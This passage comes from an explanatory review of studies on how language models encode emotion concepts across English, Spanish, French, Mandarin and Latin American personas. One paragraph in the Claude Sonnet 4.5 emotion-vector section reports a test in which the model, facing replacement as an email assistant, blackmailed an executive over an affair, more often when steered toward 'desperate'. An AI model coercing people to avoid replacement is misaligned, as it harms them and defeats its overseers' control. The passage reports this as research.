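"Angry" is on every English list, but its Spanish counterpart, *enojado*, is on none of the Spanish lists, even though it was among the 200 Spanish words. If the models had simply attached *frustrado* to the English concept, *enojado* should be on the Spanish lists too. The French lists are mixed, with "furious" in every model alongside "depressed" or "disappointed", although Ries and colleagues describe French as resembling Spanish. This is roughly what one should expect, because Soriano and Ogarkova's French speakers also fell between the English and Spanish speakers in how closely they tied frustration to anger.

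The evidence on pride is weaker. Ries and colleagues report that the Mandarin word *zìháo* ("proud") has negative neighbours where the English word has mostly positive ones. This contrast is clear only in Gemma, where "ashamed" and "guilty" are among the five words closest to *zìháo*. In Ministral, "ashamed" comes fifth in both languages. In Qwen, the Mandarin neighbours include "gratified", "honoured", "glad" and "satisfied", and the only one that could be negative is *jiāo'ào*, which can mean either proud or arrogant.

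It isn't clear that the models ought to show a difference here. *The meaning of pride across cultures* (van Osch, Breugelmans and colleagues, 2013) found only limited variation, mostly in how people express pride and less in how they experience it. *Individual Pride and Collective Pride* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that American news and blogs mention pride in oneself more often than Chinese ones do, and pride in one's relationships less often. That is a difference in what people are proud of, and doesn't show that pride is less pleasant in China. Havaldar and colleagues had tried a similar test on the older model XLM-RoBERTa, comparing English with Japanese. English pride was slightly more pleasant in the model than Japanese pride, as they predicted, but not more activated, and they called the result inconclusive.

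### All four languages in one network

Besides mapping each language separately, Ries and colleagues put all 800 words into a single network to see whether translations would end up together. At first they mostly didn't. Words from the same language resemble each other whatever they mean, so the communities largely followed language. In the middle third of each model's layers, 13 to 27% of translation pairs shared a community, against 5 to 10% by chance.

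The researchers then used a regression to estimate and subtract the part of each similarity that came from the languages of the two words. The proportion of translation pairs in the same community rose to between 61 and 81%, compared with 16 to 21% by chance. In Qwen, one community had the words for "happy", "grateful" and "proud" in all four languages, and another had the words for fear and worry. A third contained "betrayed", "rejected" and "loved", so the model had grouped feelings by what other people do to someone, whether or not the feeling is pleasant.

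This is better evidence of common structure, although Ries and colleagues take it as further evidence of language-specific structure. If each language had its own arrangement of emotions, its words wouldn't fall into the same groups as their translations so often. The choice of pairs somewhat favours agreement, because the researchers counted two words as translations when the model itself translated both into the same English word.

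The common groups are broad enough to be consistent with the findings on frustration. One of Qwen's communities contains "angry", "frustrated" and "sad" along with *enojado*, *frustrado* and *triste*. Within that community, "frustrated" can still be closer to anger and *frustrado* closer to discouragement. Jackson and colleagues' networks of human languages also show broad agreement with finer differences.

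### Recovering valence and arousal

Ries and colleagues also tested how plainly the hidden states record valence and arousal. They used a minimum description length probe, because an ordinary linear probe with enough examples may memorise answers that the hidden states hardly contain. Their method measures how many bits it would take to send all the valence scores to somebody who already has the hidden states. The sender trains a probe on a small batch of examples, uses it to predict the next batch and sends only the corrections, then retrains on everything sent so far and continues. If the hidden states record valence plainly, the probe learns it early and the message is short, and this reduction in length is called compression.

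Compression was higher for valence than for arousal in every model. In Qwen and Gemma, Mandarin valence was about as easy to recover as French and Spanish valence. In Ministral, it was harder to recover than valence in any other language, as one would expect if Ministral was trained on little Chinese text.

The scores came from lists of words with ratings in each language. To find out whose ratings fit the models better, the researchers replaced them with English ones. They had the model translate each Spanish, French or Mandarin feeling into English, looked up English speakers' ratings of the translations, and trained new probes to predict those from the original, untranslated stories. They reported the result as the share of the gap to English that the switch closed:

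share recovered = (compression with English-derived scores − compression with native scores) / (compression for English text − compression with native scores)

If compression were 1.0 bit per example for Spanish text with native scores, 1.3 for Spanish text with English-derived scores, and 2.0 for English text, the share would be (1.3 − 1.0) / (2.0 − 1.0), or 30%. A negative share means the native scores fit better.

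English-derived valence scores were easier to recover from French and Spanish text than native scores were, but this was not true of Mandarin text. For Mandarin, the share was about zero in Ministral, negative in the early and middle layers of Gemma, and mostly negative in Qwen. Ries and colleagues connect the French and Spanish results with earlier findings that multilingual models are centred on English.

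The French half of that reading is weak because the "native" French ratings come from English ratings that were translated and extended by machine. In *Learning and Evaluating Emotion Lexicons for 91 Languages* (2020), Buechel, Rücker and Hahn translated about 14,000 English words that people had rated and copied each rating to the translation. They then trained a program on the copied ratings to score every other word in the language, which for French came to about two million. The method assumes that a word and its translation have the same emotional value, the very assumption in question here. They checked it against human ratings in 12 languages, but not French. The French comparison is therefore between two sets of scores derived from English, and Ries and colleagues acknowledge that the French list lacks native ratings.

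The Spanish ratings do come from Spanish speakers, so that comparison means more. Even so, English-derived scores could be easier to recover for reasons unrelated to English concepts. Spanish and English speakers may mostly agree on which feelings are pleasant, so that the less noisy English ratings do well on Spanish text. Averaging the ratings of several translations removes some random error, and the scores may partly reflect what the model already represents, since it produced the translations. But these two advantages are a less likely explanation, because they would apply to Mandarin too, where the English scores didn't help.

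### Features that English and Chinese have in common

Wu and colleagues, whose predictions of human word ratings came up in connection with the Korean study, compared English and Chinese by taking hidden states apart. Each number in a hidden state contributes to many unrelated meanings, which makes it hard to say what two languages have in common. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. If *x* is the hidden state, the autoencoder finds strengths *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero, such that

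*x* ≈ *z*₁*f*₁ + *z*₂*f*₂ + *z*₃*f*₃ + …

Each *f* is a fixed direction, called a feature. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding the hidden state accurately with as few features as possible, so a feature often represents one thing a person can recognise.

Wu and colleagues started with 26 emotions and used records of which words come to mind when English or Chinese speakers hear each emotion's name. For each emotion, they kept up to ten associated words, those with features most similar to the name's, and collected every feature the words activated. They call the features collected across all 26 emotions a language's emotion space. In an early layer of Gemma-2-9B, the English space has 8,249 features and the Chinese space has 7,947, with 5,662 in common.

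This means that about 69% of the English features are also in the Chinese space, which sounds like a great deal. But that dictionary has only 16,384 features, so each emotion space takes up about half of it. Two random selections of the same sizes would have about 4,000 features in common. The published counts also allow the same percentage to be worked out for other layers and for larger dictionaries:

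| Depth in the model | Gemma, smaller dictionary | Gemma, larger dictionary | Llama, smaller dictionary | Llama, larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 69% | 40% | 74% | 53% |
| One half | 63% | 57% | 65% | 49% |
| Three quarters | 31% | 19% | 47% | 32% |

A larger dictionary always lowers the proportion of emotion features that English and Chinese share, probably because it divides a general feature into several narrower ones, some of which respond to only one language. The proportion is also lowest three quarters of the way through each model. Late layers prepare the next word, which has to be in a particular language. Because the proportion depends heavily on the layer and the dictionary size, no single figure describes a model.

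The common features predicted people's ratings about as well as the whole dictionary did, and significantly better than features outside both emotion spaces. Valence was easier to predict than arousal, as Ries and colleagues also found. Accuracy may fall from one language to the other partly because of translation. The study pairs "awe" with *jìngzhòng*, which is closer to respect, and "entrapment" with *xiànjǐng*, a trap one might fall into. The journal version, *Decoding and controlling emotion in LLMs through human-aligned representational geometry* (2026), emphasises what the two languages have in common.

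Other studies also find broad agreement between languages. *Emotions Where Art Thou* reports a common emotional subspace across datasets in five languages. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted directions that make a model sort text by emotion, each from examples in one language (English, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian). In Qwen3-8B, one of the models in which *frustrado* and "frustrated" have different neighbours, the directions from different languages had cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.96. The model seems to label emotions the same way across these languages, but it could still arrange the emotions themselves differently in each one.

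In *Lost in Activations* (2026), Singh, De Clercq and Lefever studied neurons, the single numbers in a model's hidden states. They used a version of XLM-RoBERTa trained to classify emotions and tested it on Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian. About 15% of the emotion-sensitive neurons responded in all four languages and about 35% in only one. Neurons that responded in all four were more common for fear and joy than for love. The counts are rough because the classifier was trained on English examples and was not very accurate (its average F1 score was between 0.35 and 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1).

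### Why explicit ratings look more English

The Korean experiment and the maps from hidden states may conflict less than they appear to. Kwon and colleagues had ratings from both groups of people for the same words, so they could see that their models shifted only slightly towards Korean speakers. Ries and colleagues had no such ratings for their 200 words, so they could detect a shift but not measure its size. The Mandarin map inside Qwen might be as close to English speakers' judgments as GPT-4o's Korean answers were.

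The stories may also have supplied some of the structure. In these models a word's hidden state depends on all the text before it, so the one for *frustrado* reflects both the word and what the Spanish writers had just described. If people tell similar stories before writing *frustrado* and *desanimado* ("discouraged"), the two will be close together even in a model whose concepts are entirely English. The Korean experiment used bare pairs of words, so the model had to supply the relation. A simple check would be to put all 200 words into a neutral sentence such as "I am X" and redraw the maps. The earlier study of untranslatable Korean emotion words used a similar sentence and still found them separate from English words, so stories are unlikely to explain everything.

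A similarity score from 0 to 100 also has little room for cultural detail. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), researchers translated open-ended answers from several languages into English, and a second model could still match most of them to the culture of the original language. A model may therefore draw on local knowledge when it writes a paragraph in Chinese but use little of it when it gives a similarity score.

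Another possible reason is post-training. Ries and colleagues used base models, which have only been through pretraining, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 have also been post-trained as assistants. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) argues that pretraining data contain varied cultural signals, and that post-training reduces this variety because it concentrates on reasoning, coding and mathematics. If so, the base versions of the two assistants might have given ratings closer to those of Koreans.

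Post-training doesn't affect all models the same way, though. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested whether models put a culture's norms or a person's own preferences first. Post-training moved Llama towards personal preferences and Qwen slightly the same way, but it moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards cultural norms. That experiment didn't involve emotion words, but Wu and colleagues studied them in post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama and still found many features that belonged to only one language's emotion space. So post-training doesn't remove all such differences from the hidden states, though it may reduce them. Comparing the 200-word maps of a base model and its post-trained version would show by how much.

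A model may also represent a distinction without using it. Its hidden states might place *frustrado* near discouragement while the later steps that produce a rating rely on something closer to the English concept. Ries and colleagues recorded hidden states but did not change them, which would be necessary to find out whether these differences affect what a model writes. Wu and colleagues did change hidden states, and made Gemma's answers sadder or more excited in both English and Chinese. But their descriptions are inconsistent about whether the directions they added for the Chinese answers came from Chinese or English words, so it is unclear whether an English emotion direction has the same effect on Chinese text.

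## The emotion vectors of Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found a direction in the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a company model from September 2025, for each of 171 emotions. They call these directions emotion vectors. They also altered the model's emotion representations and measured how its choices changed. The arrangement of the vectors resembles psychologists' maps of human emotion, which run from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to agitated. But speakers of nearly every language make those two distinctions, so the resemblance is poor evidence about whose emotion concepts Claude learned.

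### Turning stories into vectors

The researchers started with 171 English words, including "happy", "smug", "awestruck" and "grief-stricken". For each word, they asked Claude to write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence or two siblings who inherit their grandmother's house. This comes to 205,200 stories. They told Claude not to use the word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the feeling through gestures, speech and events.

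They then ran the stories back through Claude and recorded its hidden states, skipping the start of each story because the emotion might not be clear yet. For each emotion, they averaged the hidden states across all its stories into a single list of numbers. They then subtracted the average across all 171 emotions to isolate what distinguishes that emotion from the others.

Some of what was left had nothing to do with emotion. To find this part, the researchers ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They took enough of these directions to cover half the variation in the neutral text, and removed them from every emotion vector. If *u* is the vector before cleaning and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the unwanted directions, each of length 1, the cleaned vector is

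*v* = *u* − (*u*·*p*₁)*p*₁ − (*u*·*p*₂)*p*₂ − …

Suppose the average for grief is (5, 3, 4) and the average for all emotions is (3, 2, 4). The difference is (2, 1, 0). If neutral text varies only in the first number, cleaning removes the 2 and leaves (0, 1, 0).

The vectors respond to the meaning of a passage as well as its wording. In one test, a user says that they took some Tylenol and all their pain is gone. The "terrified" vector is more active when the dose is 8,000 milligrams than when it is 1,000, although the two messages differ by only one digit.

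### Why valence and arousal don't identify a culture

Sofroniew and colleagues applied principal component analysis again, this time to the 171 vectors. The first component accounts for 26% of the variation and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for 15% and separates serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of human ratings, the first component correlates with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66.

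Those ratings came from English speakers judging English words, though two papers differ on which list of ratings the Anthropic study used. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) identifies them as norms that the psychologists James Russell and Albert Mehrabian published in 1977. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer list of ratings for 20,000 English words and describes this as following the Anthropic study. Hollowell's account fits better, since a list that long should contain far more than 45 of the 171 emotions.

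Ratings from another population would probably have given a similar result, because valence and arousal help organise emotion words in nearly every language family that Jackson and colleagues could analyse. If a finding is about equally likely whichever emotion concepts a model has, it isn't evidence for any particular set of concepts. For example, if joy were added to the toy Persian and Dargwa models from the first section, both would separate it from grief, regret and anxiety, so a researcher who checked only valence couldn't tell the models apart.

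Arousal may be slightly more informative. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) compares what distinguishes high-arousal words from low-arousal ones in several languages. The languages broadly agree but differ in how strongly arousal is associated with themes such as bodily threat, leisure and kinship. To detect such a difference in Claude, researchers would need several populations to rate the arousal of more than 45 words. With only 45, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.66 is about 0.46 to 0.80.

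Evidence of whose emotion concepts the model inherited has to come from finer relations between emotions, such as whether grief is closer to regret or to anxiety. These relations could appear in the 59% of the variation among the vectors that the first two components don't explain. Some of that variation is noise, but it also includes whatever separates one unpleasant, agitated feeling from another.

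The Anthropic study contains one finer relation that differs between languages. When the researchers sorted the vectors into ten clusters, frustration was grouped with anger and hostility. English speakers also group frustration with anger, while Spanish speakers place *frustración* further from it. However, Claude wrote these stories in English for the word "frustrated". A model that knew both the English and the Spanish concept perfectly would have produced the same cluster, so this result doesn't show what Claude would do with *frustrado*.

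The stories seem American in their topics, which include a high school reunion, a college application essay and a coach who has to cut a player from the team, although the characters have names such as Priya, Yuki and Chen. The study prints five randomly chosen stories about a proud character. Four are about the character's own success, such as a restaurant's second Michelin star, and the fifth is about a niece's art exhibition. Liu and colleagues had found that American news and blogs mention pride in oneself more often than Chinese ones do. Five stories are too few to establish a pattern, but Hollowell generated and released a new set with the same instructions, so anyone could count how many of those are about the character's own success.

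Sofroniew and colleagues describe the two dimensions as an unsurprising check that the vectors make sense, and they expect that much simpler language software would produce something similar. They don't claim to have found a universal human structure. In their discussion, they write that models learn "culturally and linguistically grounded concepts of emotion" in pretraining. That is probably right, but it doesn't specify which culture the concepts come from.

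### How the vectors affect choices

To test whether emotion concepts affect more than the words a model uses for feelings, the researchers wrote a list of 64 activities, including formatting data into tables, being trusted with something important, and helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked Claude which activity it would prefer in every possible pair, presented in both orders, and converted the answers into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data 1,374 and the fraud 583.

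The researchers then steered the model by adding an emotion vector to its hidden states while it processed the names of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity previously level with a rival would win about 77% of comparisons after the increase and about 15% after the decrease. Across the 35 vectors tested, those more closely associated with liked activities tended to raise scores more (a correlation of 0.85).

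"Blissful" and "hostile" differ greatly in valence, so this experiment might come out the same in a model with any culture's concepts. Another experiment depends on finer distinctions. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. But subtracting "nervous" made blackmail more common, apparently because the model had fewer moral reservations.

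Nervousness and desperation are both unpleasant, high-arousal emotions, but subtracting their vectors had opposite effects on the model's behaviour. A vector's effect therefore depends not only on valence and arousal but also on finer distinctions between emotions, which vary most between languages. If a model has learned one culture's version of these distinctions, that could affect how it behaves towards people from other cultures.

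This last step is an inference, because the vectors all came from English stories. To test it directly, researchers could make one vector from English stories about people who are frustrated and another from Spanish stories about people who are *frustrado*, then add each to the same model. If the first made the model's replies more combative and the second made them more resigned, the difference between the two concepts would have changed its behavior.

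The connection between emotions and preferences seems to come mostly from pretraining, since steering had similar effects on the version of Claude that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Post-training did make "brooding" and "reflective" more active just before Claude replied, and "playful" and "exuberant" less active. But the researchers used the same vectors for both versions and assumed that their meaning hadn't changed, so the comparison can't show whether post-training makes a model's arrangement of emotions more American, as the higher English similarity of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 might suggest.

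### The same dimensions in other models

Other researchers have repeated the geometric part of the study on open models. van der Ben and colleagues examined Apertus-8B, a Swiss model designed for many languages, and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. They had each model write its own set of stories, with nine per emotion instead of 1,200, and ran both sets through both models. Hollowell used the original number of stories, newly written by Claude, on a version of Google's Gemma-2-27B that had only been through pretraining. The correlations with human ratings were as follows:

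| Model studied | Writer of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B figures are the best from any layer, so they are slightly inflated. Valence is still strong in every row, even though the models differ in developer, size and training, as one would expect of a dimension that nearly all human languages have. This doesn't show that the models share a culture, or that the multilingual Apertus has concepts that are less American than the others'.

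Arousal depends much more on the stories. Both smaller models did about twice as well or better with Gemma's stories as with Apertus's, perhaps because Gemma described bodily agitation more vividly. An emotion vector therefore reflects both the writer of the stories and the model that reads them. Hollowell makes a similar point about his own results, which concern how Gemma represents emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction. If Claude portrays pride or shame in an American way, that will affect the vectors of any model that reads its stories.

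The two dimensions don't depend on machine-written fiction. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) used English comments that people posted on Reddit. The arrangement of emotions matched English speakers' ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B. Some of the structure is present even before a model takes context into account. Hollowell found that the fixed list of numbers with which Gemma first represents each word had a correlation of 0.48 with valence but only 0.18 with arousal.

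### One emotional subspace for several languages

Some evidence suggests that one set of emotion directions serves many languages. The Chinese character 震 ("shake"), which forms part of a common Chinese word for "shocked", is among the five tokens that Claude's "surprised" vector makes most likely. The vector came from English stories, so Claude must connect English and Chinese surprise to some extent. Hollowell found more non-English words in Gemma's vectors than in Claude's.

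*Emotions Where Art Thou*, by Benjamin Reichman, Adar Avsian and Larry Heck, goes further and argues that models have a "universal emotional subspace", a small set of directions that represents emotion in any language. Reichman and colleagues took neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions, ran them through versions of Llama, OLMo and Ministral, and averaged the hidden states for each emotion. They then did the same with text by human writers in English and five other languages. This text included English tweets, Hindi short stories, German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and French articles for children.

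The cosine similarity between each emotion's average for the rewritten sentences and its average for the human text ranged from 0.84 to 0.94 in English, depending on the model, and from 0.83 to 0.94 in the other languages. So the average for text that annotators labelled as angry in Hindi or Italian points in nearly the same direction as the average for angry English text. This is good evidence that a model doesn't have a separate, unrelated system of emotions for each language.

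Two translations can point in nearly the same direction and still have different neighbours, so high similarity between them does not rule out cultural differences. For example, if anger were at 0 degrees on a circle and discouragement at 80, English "frustrated" at 30 degrees would be closer to anger, while Spanish *frustrado* at 50 degrees would be closer to discouragement. The two words would be only 20 degrees apart, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.94, as high as any average in the study.

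The study's broad labels, such as anger, sadness and fear, also hide differences of this kind. A Spanish tweet by someone who feels *frustrado* might get the label "anger" or "sadness", and the researchers would then compare it only with English text under the same label. The analysis would not show whether Spanish speakers place the feeling between the two, or which one they place it closer to.

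Reichman and colleagues also compared distances, using a measure called stress, which is zero when two sets of distances match exactly. But they describe it as comparing texts with the same emotion label, so it doesn't directly test how far anger is from sadness in each language. They acknowledge that relations within the space can be "substantially warped" even when the directions agree. Stress tended to be slightly higher outside English, but the datasets also differ in genre, with German plays and English tweets among them. The fairest comparison is between English and Spanish tweets from a single collection. Stress was 0.15 for English and 0.17 for Spanish in the base version of Llama, and 0.18 and 0.25 in Ministral. These differences are small compared with the variation within each set.

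Stress may not be sensitive enough to detect a cultural difference. The control was a set of school mathematics problems, which contain hardly any emotion. In the assistant version of Llama, their stress was 0.28, compared with an average of 0.22 for the emotional texts. Another measure, of how much distances stretch, was about 29 for the mathematics and close to 1 for four of the nine sets of emotional text. But four other sets were badly distorted in 40% to 71% of the model's layers, so this measure doesn't cleanly separate emotional text from mathematics either. The close agreement in direction suggests that the common subspace is real, but the study was not designed to find cultural differences within it.

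Kwon and colleagues' Korean and English similarity ratings would allow a better test. Korean writers could produce stories for each Korean emotion word in that study, and researchers could extract a vector for each word from an open model. They could then correlate the similarities between the vectors with the ratings from each group of speakers. People would have to write the stories, because a model might write in fluent Korean about emotions as Americans understand them.

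## Social emotions in the United States, Mexico and Chile

Psychologists distinguish emotions by their effect on relationships. Socially engaging emotions, such as friendly feelings and guilt, tie people together, while socially disengaging emotions, such as pride and anger, assert the individual. Valence doesn't capture this distinction, because friendliness and pride are both pleasant, and guilt and anger are both unpleasant. In an example from *Cultural regulation of emotion*, if Mary feels guilty about John's unhappiness, she wants to make up for what she did. If she is angry with him, she blames him and wants to confront him.

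White Americans and Latin Americans differ in whether they express engaging or disengaging emotions more strongly. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six language models reproduce this difference. When answering as white Americans, all six models expressed engaging emotions more strongly, whereas white Americans themselves reported expressing disengaging emotions more strongly. This is surprising because models were closest to English speakers in the Korean experiment.

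### What people reported

The human data come from *Emotionally Expressive Interdependence in Latin America* (Salvador, Carlier and colleagues, 2020), which surveyed 598 adults: 198 white Americans, 197 Mexicans and 203 Chileans. Participants imagined talking with friends and family about doing well or badly on an exam, or about learning that something good or bad had happened to people close to them. For each situation, they rated how strongly they would express 12 emotions, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very strongly). Four emotions were engaging, four were disengaging, and four were general feelings such as "happy" and "calm".

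Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and white Americans did the opposite. Latin Americans were also more expressive overall. Kitayama, Salvador and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Varieties of Interdependence and the Emergence of the Modern West* that Latin Americans show emotion to get along with others, while Westerners show it to reveal what they feel.

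Despite this contrast, Latin Americans and white Americans both expressed closeness and friendly feelings more than pride and self-esteem, and anger and frustration more than guilt and shame. The gap between the pleasant emotions was larger for Latin Americans, and the gap between the unpleasant ones was larger for white Americans. White Americans' overall preference for disengaging emotions therefore comes from the unpleasant ones, anger and frustration.

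Bhattacharyya and colleagues' table of emotions lists anger as engaging and guilt as disengaging, but their text and appendix have them the other way round. The text and appendix are right, because Salvador and colleagues name guilt and shame as engaging, and Kitayama and colleagues name anger as disengaging. The analysis probably used the correct version, since it reproduced the original findings when applied to the human data. If it used the table's version, the results for unpleasant emotions would be unreliable.

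Shame is harder to classify. *Properties of Central and Peripheral Concepts of Emotion in Japanese and Korean* found shame at the disengaging end in its Japanese and Korean data, possibly because people who feel ashamed withdraw from others. So cultures may differ in which emotions they treat as engaging, as well as in how strongly they express them.

### Six models with three personas

The models were DeepSeek R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Microsoft's Phi 4, Mistral 7B, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and a small OpenAI model that the paper calls both 4o-mini and o4-mini. All six were post-trained, and none is close to the strongest models of late 2026. Each prompt told the model to imagine that it could feel emotions and to answer as a white American, a Mexican or a Chilean. This is cultural prompting, which *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) studies as a simple way to change a model's cultural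 alignment.

The American persona answered in English and the other two in Spanish. Each persona had 48 questions, one for each combination of 12 emotions and four situations, and the researchers asked each question 190 times. They chose that number because two batches of 190 answers from the same model no longer differed significantly. They collected 164,160 answers in total.

The table shows how many of the six models matched each human finding, significantly reversed it, or showed no clear difference:

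| Finding in the human data | Matched | Reversed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin Americans express engaging emotions more | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| White Americans express disengaging emotions more | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Among pleasant emotions, engaging ones are stronger | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| That gap is larger for Latin Americans | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Among unpleasant emotions, disengaging ones are stronger | 5 | 1 | 0 |
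| That gap is larger for white Americans | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Latin Americans are more expressive overall | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Pleasant emotions are stronger than unpleasant ones | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Most models were right about pleasant and unpleasant emotions separately but wrong about white Americans overall. This can happen because the overall result depends on the sizes of the gaps between engaging and disengaging emotions, as well as their directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that white Americans rate pleasant engaging emotions at 4.0 and pleasant disengaging ones at 3.9, and unpleasant ones at 2.0 and 2.5. Their averages are 3.0 for engaging emotions and 3.2 for disengaging ones. A model that rates the pleasant emotions at 5.0 and 4.0 and the unpleasant ones at 1.5 and 2.0 has averages of 3.25 and 3.0. Both gaps are in the right direction, but the overall result is reversed because the model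 rates pleasant engaging emotions, such as friendliness and closeness, too high.

The real models' ratings had this pattern, with a larger gap between engaging and disengaging emotions when the emotions were pleasant than when they were unpleasant. The exaggeration affected even the situation in which people most favour pride, doing well on an exam. People in all three countries, especially white Americans, then expressed disengaging emotions more strongly than engaging ones. But Gemini and Qwen, answering as white Americans, gave higher ratings to closeness and friendliness than to pride and self-esteem.

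### How narrow the answers were

The models also varied their answers much less than people did. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured this with the effective number of ratings in use:

*N* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the share of answers at point *i* of the six-point scale. *N* is 6 if answers are spread evenly over all six points, 2 if they are split equally between two points, and about 1.4 if 90% are at one point and 10% at another. The average *N* was 4.94 for white Americans and 2.79 for the models answering as them. It was 5.26 for both Mexicans and Chileans, compared with 3.30 for the models answering as Mexicans and 3.23 for those answering as Chileans.

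Part of this difference comes from the study's design. The 198 Americans had different ages, temperaments and families, while the model received the same short description 190 times. A fairer comparison would give the model a different life history each time. Still, the models' ratings correlated 0.72 with each other on average and only 0.47 with people's, so the models also shared a pattern of answers that differed from the human one.

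Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often, barely increased the variety of most models' answers. Qwen's answers became more varied, by about 3.4 effective ratings for the American persona, but then matched fewer of the human findings. The lack of variety is therefore not the main reason why the averages were wrong.

Because the models' answers vary so little, even very small differences can also be statistically significant. All six models significantly reversed the finding about white Americans, but that doesn't show how large the reversal was.

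### English and Spanish prompts

When the researchers asked the Mexican and Chilean personas the questions in English instead of Spanish, every model matched the human findings better. Scores rose by 1 point for Mistral and Qwen and by up to 4 for Gemini, with each match counted as +1 and each reversal as −1. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge of Latin American culture is better encoded in English than in Spanish.

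The improvement could also come from how models use the rating scale. In the original design, the American persona answered in English and the others in Spanish, so if a model tends to give higher ratings in English, its white Americans will seem more expressive. Switching everyone to English removes this difference. All the changes were in the three findings that compare white Americans with the others, as this explanation predicts. But better cultural knowledge could produce the same pattern, partly because the models already matched most of the other five findings. Asking the American persona to answer in Spanish would help to decide between the two explanations, since a drop in its ratings would show that the language was responsible.

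The switch could not affect the finding about white Americans, because that persona was already answering in English. A forced-choice test gives a better idea of how far the models were from the human pattern. The researchers had each persona choose which of two emotions it would express more strongly, one engaging and one disengaging, with both pleasant or both unpleasant. All the prompts were in English. The engaging emotion won this percentage of the time:

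| Model | White American persona | Latin American personas |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | 54.8 | 60.7 |
| Gemini | 45.4 | 58.7 |
| DeepSeek | 54.4 | 69.6 |
| Phi | 63.5 | 63.0 |
| Mistral | 57.0 | 63.0 |
| Qwen | 69.0 | 96.7 |

Five of the models still favoured engaging emotions for white Americans, the result Bhattacharyya and colleagues emphasise. But in every model except Phi, the Latin American personas chose engaging emotions more often than the American one did. The difference between the groups is therefore usually in the right direction, though the models may choose engaging emotions too often for both. The size of any excess is unclear because nobody gave people the same forced choice. The prompt also asked which emotion the persona would express "more strongly and appropriately", and the word "appropriately" may favour the politer emotion.

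### Possible explanations

Post-training may explain why models favour engaging emotions for both groups. Developers reward assistants for being friendly, and a model may stay friendly when it plays somebody else. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest a link with sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user. In *Too Polite to be Human*, Park, Kim and Kim (2025) similarly found that most models expressed empathy more intensely than people did in Korean conversations. Neither larger models nor extra training on Korean consistently improved the results. However, post-training doesn't always make a model more outgoing, and it seems to have made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less so.

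Stereotypes are another possible explanation. Americans may value warmth and often write about themselves as warm, even if they express anger more strongly than guilt. A model that learned this self-image would exaggerate the friendliness of white Americans in particular. This explanation fits the original ratings, in which the American persona expressed engaging emotions more strongly than the Latin American ones in every model but Qwen. It fits the forced choices less well, since the Latin American personas usually favoured engaging emotions more than the American one did in that test.

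A model may also be able to describe a culture correctly without answering as a member of it would. The researchers tested something close to this by asking the models, with no persona, whether a white American or a Latin American would express a given emotion more strongly. The OpenAI model, Gemini and DeepSeek chose the Latin American 74% to 86% of the time, in line with the human data. Their personas' ratings also agreed with the human data once all the prompts were in English, so these three models show no clear gap between how they describe Latin Americans and how they answer as them. Qwen's Latin American personas were also more expressive, in line with the human data, but when asked directly it chose the Latin American only 2.4% of the time. Mistral showed the same conflict less extremely, choosing the Latin American 14% of the time.

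The agreeable manner seems the most likely of these explanations to be the main cause, because it accounts for the shift in both groups. But the study didn't collect emotion ratings without a persona or test models without post-training. Researchers could test this by giving the same questions to the pretrained and post-trained versions of an open model in three ways: with no persona, with the white American persona, and as a request to predict how white Americans answered the survey.

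If the assistant's manner is the cause, the post-trained version, but not the pretrained one, should favour engaging emotions even without a persona. If a stereotype is the cause, both versions should favour these emotions only when the prompt mentions white Americans, including when they predict the survey results. If the error comes from role-playing, the model's predictions should match the human data, but its answers in persona should not.

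### Other tests of emotion across cultures

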